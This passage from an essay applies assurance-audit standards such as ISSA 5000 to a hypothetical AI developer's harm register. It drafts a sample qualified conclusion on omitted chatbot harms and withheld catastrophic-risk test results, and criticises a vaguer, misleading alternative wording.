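The other is an *emphasis of matter* paragraph, which directs readers to something important that the company has already disclosed. The IAASB's example is doubt about whether a company can stay in business, which could affect its forecasts. If Larkfield explained in its register that it had changed its severity scale in June, the auditor might draw attention to that explanation, because readers could otherwise think the product had become safer when only the label had changed. The auditor must add that the conclusion is not modified on this point.

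Neither can replace a modified conclusion, although a developer may well prefer them because "catastrophic risks are inherently uncertain" sounds better than "we could not see the test results". The auditor can ask whether better records or more cooperation would have provided enough evidence. If so, the problem is missing evidence, and the auditor should address it in the conclusion.

Uncertainty about the future doesn't by itself prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion. Auditors of forecasts can't determine whether a forecast will come true, but they can examine whether its assumptions are a reasonable basis for it. An auditor could do the same for a developer's estimate that its model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, provided the developer shared its scenarios and tests.

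### One conclusion or several

ISSA 5000 allows separate conclusions on different subjects, at different levels of assurance. In another of the IAASB's model reports, the auditor gives reasonable assurance on a company's climate disclosures and limited assurance on everything else, under separate headings.

An auditor of a harm register could divide the conclusion into identification, ranking and escalation, meaning how news of a harm reaches someone with the power to act. This would show readers what needs repair. At Larkfield, escalation failed, since the cancellation messages never got past the marketing team. Dividing the conclusion by type of harm would suit readers with a particular concern, such as a bank worried about leaked passwords.

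A single conclusion would force the auditor to hide either the developer's good work or its failures. In the platform audits, readers learned little when one failed duty made the whole opinion negative.

Splitting the conclusion also has drawbacks. Three parts of the process and four types of harm would produce 12 conclusions, more than most readers would follow. The parts also depend on each other. An auditor could truthfully call a ranking consistent even if the worst harm was missing from it, so the auditor should state that a conclusion on ranking covers only the harms listed.

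A developer might also seek assurance only on the parts it expects to pass. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants lists keeping positive information while leaving out negative information as a sign that the scope may be inappropriate. Avoiding a modified conclusion isn't a reasonable justification for changing the terms partway through to remove a subject.

A more serious objection is that many readers will treat any audit as a safety certificate. Suppose an auditor gives Larkfield two clean conclusions and a disclaimer on catastrophic harms. Larkfield could announce that it had "completed an independent safety audit", and few customers would read far enough to find the disclaimer. Dividing the conclusion might even help Larkfield by giving it something favourable to quote.

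The accounting rules offer some protection. An auditor shouldn't report through a symbol unless a written report is readily available. Before accepting the work, the auditor should also consider whether the client plans to misuse the auditor's name. The contract could also require Larkfield to publish all the conclusions together. Putting the disclaimer first would help readers who look only at the opening lines.

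These measures won't stop every misleading headline, but a single conclusion is just as easy to present as a seal of approval and gives careful readers less information. Splitting the conclusion is therefore better, provided the auditor keeps the number of parts small and doesn't add an overall pass.

### A conclusion for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's latest register, dated 30 September, lists 34 harms. The auditor's omission test finds two unexplained gaps, both involving the companion chatbot:

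- A controlling partner can pick up a user's phone and ask the chatbot what the user has confided. Two charities had written to Larkfield's press office about this.
- The chatbot messages users under 18 at night, and some lose sleep. Parents had complained, but their messages went to the billing team.

The auditor searches the rest of both teams' files and finds no other missing harms. Using the dominance test, the auditor finds one pair in the wrong order. Larkfield ranks deleted customer data above emotional dependence, although it gives them the same severity and rates dependence as more likely. It offers no figures to justify this order.

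Four of the 34 entries concern catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons. An outside laboratory tested the model for these dangers but refuses to release the results, and Larkfield itself has only a one-page summary. The auditor might conclude:

> Larkfield engaged us to report on how it identified and ranked catastrophic harms, but we disclaim a conclusion on that part of its process and register because the laboratory that tested for them would not release its results and we could not obtain enough evidence elsewhere. We give a qualified limited assurance conclusion on how Larkfield identified other harms. Except for two omissions, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that its process did not suit its business, or that its register of 30 September did not meet our published criteria for listing harms. The register omits the use of the chatbot's memory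 by controlling partners, and loss of sleep among users under 18, although Larkfield had evidence of both and gave no adequate reason for leaving them out. We give a qualified reasonable assurance opinion on the ranking. In our opinion, the order of the 30 other harms in the register is consistent with Larkfield's own ratings, except that it ranks deleted customer data above emotional dependence, although it rates them as equally severe and dependence as more likely. Most of these harms have no agreed severity scale, and we do not conclude that Larkfield's ratings or ranking are correct, or that its products are safe.

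### Why the auditor chose these words

The disclaimer uses "engaged us to report" in place of the usual statement that the auditor has done the work. The IAASB recommends similar wording because the auditor never obtained enough evidence for a conclusion. The disclaimer also leaves out the usual summary of work, since a long list of procedures could make readers think the auditor had done enough.

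The reason for the disclaimer matters. If Larkfield had run no tests and guessed its ratings, the auditor would have found a fault and should have considered an adverse conclusion. If Larkfield itself had withheld the results, the auditor should have said so and asked whether it could trust the other evidence Larkfield supplied.

"Except for" suits the omissions because the auditor investigated their causes and found no more gaps. If the billing team's files had contained ten other unlisted harms, the fault would probably have been pervasive. Naming the two harms lets a parent or a charity see what Larkfield missed. "No adequate reason" refers to the published criteria, which require a reason that accounts for the developer's own evidence.

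The phrase "nothing has come to our attention" signals limited assurance, and the full report would have to describe the search that supports it. The auditor should list the teams interviewed and the files searched, and could add what the auditor did not do, such as read a random sample of conversations. The IAASB warns that this longer description can make limited assurance look more thorough than reasonable assurance, so the auditor should explain the difference.

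The auditor can use the stronger wording "in our opinion" because it checked all 435 pairs among the 30 harms. The phrase "consistent with Larkfield's own ratings" makes clear that the opinion doesn't cover the ratings themselves. The reversed pair justifies a qualification because Larkfield spends far more on preventing data deletion than on preventing emotional dependence, and readers might judge the company differently if they knew about the reversal. A reversed pair near the bottom of the register might not have justified one.

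The auditor reports directly on Larkfield's process and register, rather than on a statement Larkfield has made about them. The AUASB calls this a *direct engagement*. In an *attestation engagement*, someone else does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. ISSA 5000 covers only attestation engagements on sustainability information, so Larkfield's auditor is using its forms by analogy.

The choice could change the conclusion readers see. Under ISSA 5000, the auditor can give an unqualified conclusion with an emphasis of matter if the company's own statement properly describes a material fault and the contract requires a conclusion on that statement. Larkfield could therefore admit to two omissions in its statement and receive an unqualified conclusion on the accuracy of that admission.

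### A weaker version

An auditor who wanted to keep Larkfield as a client might write this instead:

> We reviewed Larkfield's approach to AI harms against recognised assurance standards. We saw nothing significant to suggest that the approach is not substantially in line with good practice. Larkfield is still strengthening its coverage in certain areas. Catastrophic risks are inherently uncertain.

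The two omissions have become "certain areas", and the reversed pair is missing. "Inherent uncertainty" hides that test results exist but the auditor couldn't see them. A reader would probably think the auditor had examined catastrophic harms and found them hard to measure.

"Good practice" refers to no published criteria, so nobody could check the conclusion or repeat the work. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants warns against imprecise phrases such as "substantial compliance". It also warns that "by reference to" a standard may lead readers to believe the auditor met all of its requirements. The paragraph is also undated, so Larkfield could keep quoting it after launching a new product.

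The word "significant" is the most misleading part of the conclusion. The auditor found two unexplained omissions and privately decided that they don't matter. A parent whose child talks to the chatbot at 3 a.m. might disagree, but would have no way of knowing about the omissions or the decision.
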